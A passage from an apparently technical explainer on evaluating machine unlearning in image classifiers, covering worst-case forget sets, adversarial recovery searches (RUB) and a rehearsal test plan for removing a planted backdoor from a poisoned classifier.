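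The table compares random and worst-case forget sets, each containing 10% of CIFAR-10. It gives each model's error on the forget set and the share of that set that a membership attack classified as unused in training, averaged over ten trials.

| Method | Error, random | Error, worst case | Judged unused, random | Judged unused, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.3% | 0% | 12.9% | 0% |
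| CFk | 0.02% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 12.4% | 0.01% | 22.4% | 0.04% |
| Random relabelling | 3.6% | 1.9% | 28.0% | 96.7% |
| SalUn | 1.5% | 1.0% | 16.2% | 96.4% |

The retrained model classified every picture in the worst-case set correctly without training on any of them. These pictures are very typical, so the model can learn everything they contain from the rest of the data. They are hard to forget only in the sense that the model keeps classifying them correctly. Judged against retraining, there is almost nothing to remove, and deleting the worst-case set even left test accuracy slightly higher than deleting a random set did. These pictures are the opposite of the outliers that slowed gradient descent in the second section.

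A method that does nothing will therefore pass this test. CFk hardly changed the model's behaviour on the random set, where the model's error should have risen to 5.3%, but it matched retraining almost perfectly on the worst-case set. The test is better at detecting methods that do too much. Random relabelling and SalUn made the attack classify almost all of the pictures as unused, when it should have classified none of them that way. Fan and colleagues describe this as a false sense of effectiveness.

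Li and colleagues later used a simpler rule, taking the 1,000 pictures with the lowest loss in the original model as the worst case and the 1,000 with the highest loss as the best case. The retrained model got 93.1% of the low-loss pictures right, so this set was less extreme than Fan and colleagues'. The names are also misleading, because SCRUB's accuracy was 6.9 points above the retrained model's on the "worst" set and 31.9 points above it on the "best" one. A model has to memorise high-loss pictures, so they are better for testing whether a method has removed anything. A tester should use both kinds, because typical, low-loss pictures help catch methods that remove too much, while unusual, high-loss ones help catch methods that remove too little.

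### Searching for what is left

All these tests use fixed inputs. *RUB* (Robust Unlearning Benchmark; Xuan and Li, 2025) instead searches for inputs that bring the forgotten answer back. It covers 15 unlearning methods for models that classify images, fill in missing parts of images or generate images from text.

For classifiers, the search starts with a forgotten picture $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the unlearned model $f_u$ answer as the original model $f$ did:

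$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f_u(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the picture looking the same. The tester has full access to both models and the forget set, so the result is meant to show the most that anyone could recover. An outsider with only the unlearned model would find the search harder.

Xuan and Li removed whole classes from three image datasets. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten pictures before and after the search, which could change pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

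| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Further training | 20.6% → 99.96% | 0.5% → 99.3% | 79.0% → 99.99% |
| ℓ1-sparsity | 0% → 98.3% | 1.3% → 99.8% | 46.0% → 99.99% |
| Random relabelling | 0% → 5.8% | 3.2% → 51.5% | 2.1% → 99.8% |
| SalUn | 0% → 7.1% | 4.1% → 61.6% | 6.0% → 99.98% |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ1-sparsity looked the same as retraining until the search recovered nearly all of the class. SalUn and random relabelling resisted better, but doubling the limit raised recovery to about 27% for both. Neither offered real protection on Tiny ImageNet.

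The retrained model's perfect record is partly due to the choice of task. The model still has an output for the missing class, but it was trained to give that output a low score on every picture, so a small change to the pixels can't raise the score enough for the model to pick that class. If the forget set were a random sample, the retrained model would classify about 90% of the pictures correctly before any search, and small changes can push an ordinary classifier towards most of the classes it was trained on. Recovery is evidence of leftover knowledge only if the same search fails on the reference model.

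### A test plan for a poisoned classifier

Suppose the company that has identified 50 of its 500 poisoned photographs wants to know whether an unlearning method will remove the backdoor. It can test the method on a similar dataset that it trusts. It plants the white pixels and false labels in 500 photographs and gives the method only 50 of them. It then trains three kinds of model: one on all the data, one without the 50, and one without any of the 500. The model without any of the 500 is the reference. The model without the 50 shows how much deleting those photographs achieves on its own. The model trained on all the data is the starting point for unlearning and the control for every test.

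The company should run the following tests on all of the models, including the unlearned one.

| Test | If the unlearned model matches the reference, this rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Add the white pixels to test pictures from the other nine classes and count how many go to class zero | The backdoor working as planted | A changed trigger working |
| Measure corrected accuracy on the same pictures | Wrong answers that have only moved to another class | Damage to ordinary pictures |
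| Measure accuracy on ordinary pictures, class by class | General damage, or damage to one class | Damage to rare kinds of picture within a class |
| Move, fade or recolour the trigger, and blur or compress the pictures | A repair that works only for the exact trigger | Variants nobody tried |
| Search for small changes that send triggered pictures to class zero | Easily recovered traces near the trigger | A stronger search succeeding |
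| Plant Gaussian noise in other samples and unlearn them | A large remaining trace of individual samples | The backdoor surviving |

If the first test leaves out pictures from class zero, the share of triggered pictures that a clean model classifies as class zero should be close to zero, instead of the 10% in Li and colleagues' test. If a model classifies none of 1,000 triggered pictures as class zero, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, by the usual rule that the upper limit is about $3/n$ when there are no failures in $n$ trials.

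The altered triggers serve the same purpose as reworded questions for a language model. The search needs a tighter limit than Xuan and Li used, because class zero is a real class and the reference model can also be fooled into choosing it. The company should choose a limit at which the search rarely succeeds on the reference model. If the search succeeds almost every time on both models, the test can't distinguish them.

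For the noise test, an average of 0.02 over 750 samples would put the upper end of the 95% range at about 0.09, which is about a quarter of the 0.346 in Pawelczyk and colleagues' example. That would rule out a trace larger than about 0.09, but not a smaller one.

Each test needs more than one run. In Fan and colleagues' random deletions, SCRUB's test accuracy averaged 83.2% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Nine runs at about 89% and one at about 30% would produce roughly those figures. A company that ran SCRUB once would probably see a good result and not learn that the method sometimes performs very badly. It should repeat the training and unlearning about five times, with different random starting points and different choices of the 50 known photographs, and report the worst run as well as the average. If accuracy varies by 0.3 points between runs, five runs of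 each model can detect an average difference of about 0.4 points, but not a much smaller one.

The company should also count all the computation, including runs with settings that failed. SCRUB took 3% of the retraining time in Li and colleagues' tests, so trying 34 settings would take longer than retraining once. L-CODEC took eight times as long as retraining, and Amnesiac needed 428 gigabytes to store its training updates. For a fair comparison, the company should allow further training the same total computation. It should choose settings on one part of the known bad photographs and test on another, because testing on the same photographs could make the method look better than it is.

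The rehearsal takes 15 training runs if the company trains each of the three models five times. A smaller network would reduce the computation, but its results might not apply to the full-size one. Once the company has chosen a method and its settings, it can apply them to the real classifier and repeat the tests that need only the trigger and clean pictures. If the results are much worse than in the rehearsal, the real attack probably differs from the planted one.

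Targeted poison is harder to test because each target needs its own poison and its own trained model. Only about 29 of Pawelczyk and colleagues' 100 attacks worked before any unlearning. Even if an unlearning method repaired all 29, its true failure rate could be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 working attacks, which means more than 1,000 attempts. Each attempt takes half an hour to create the poison, plus a full training run.
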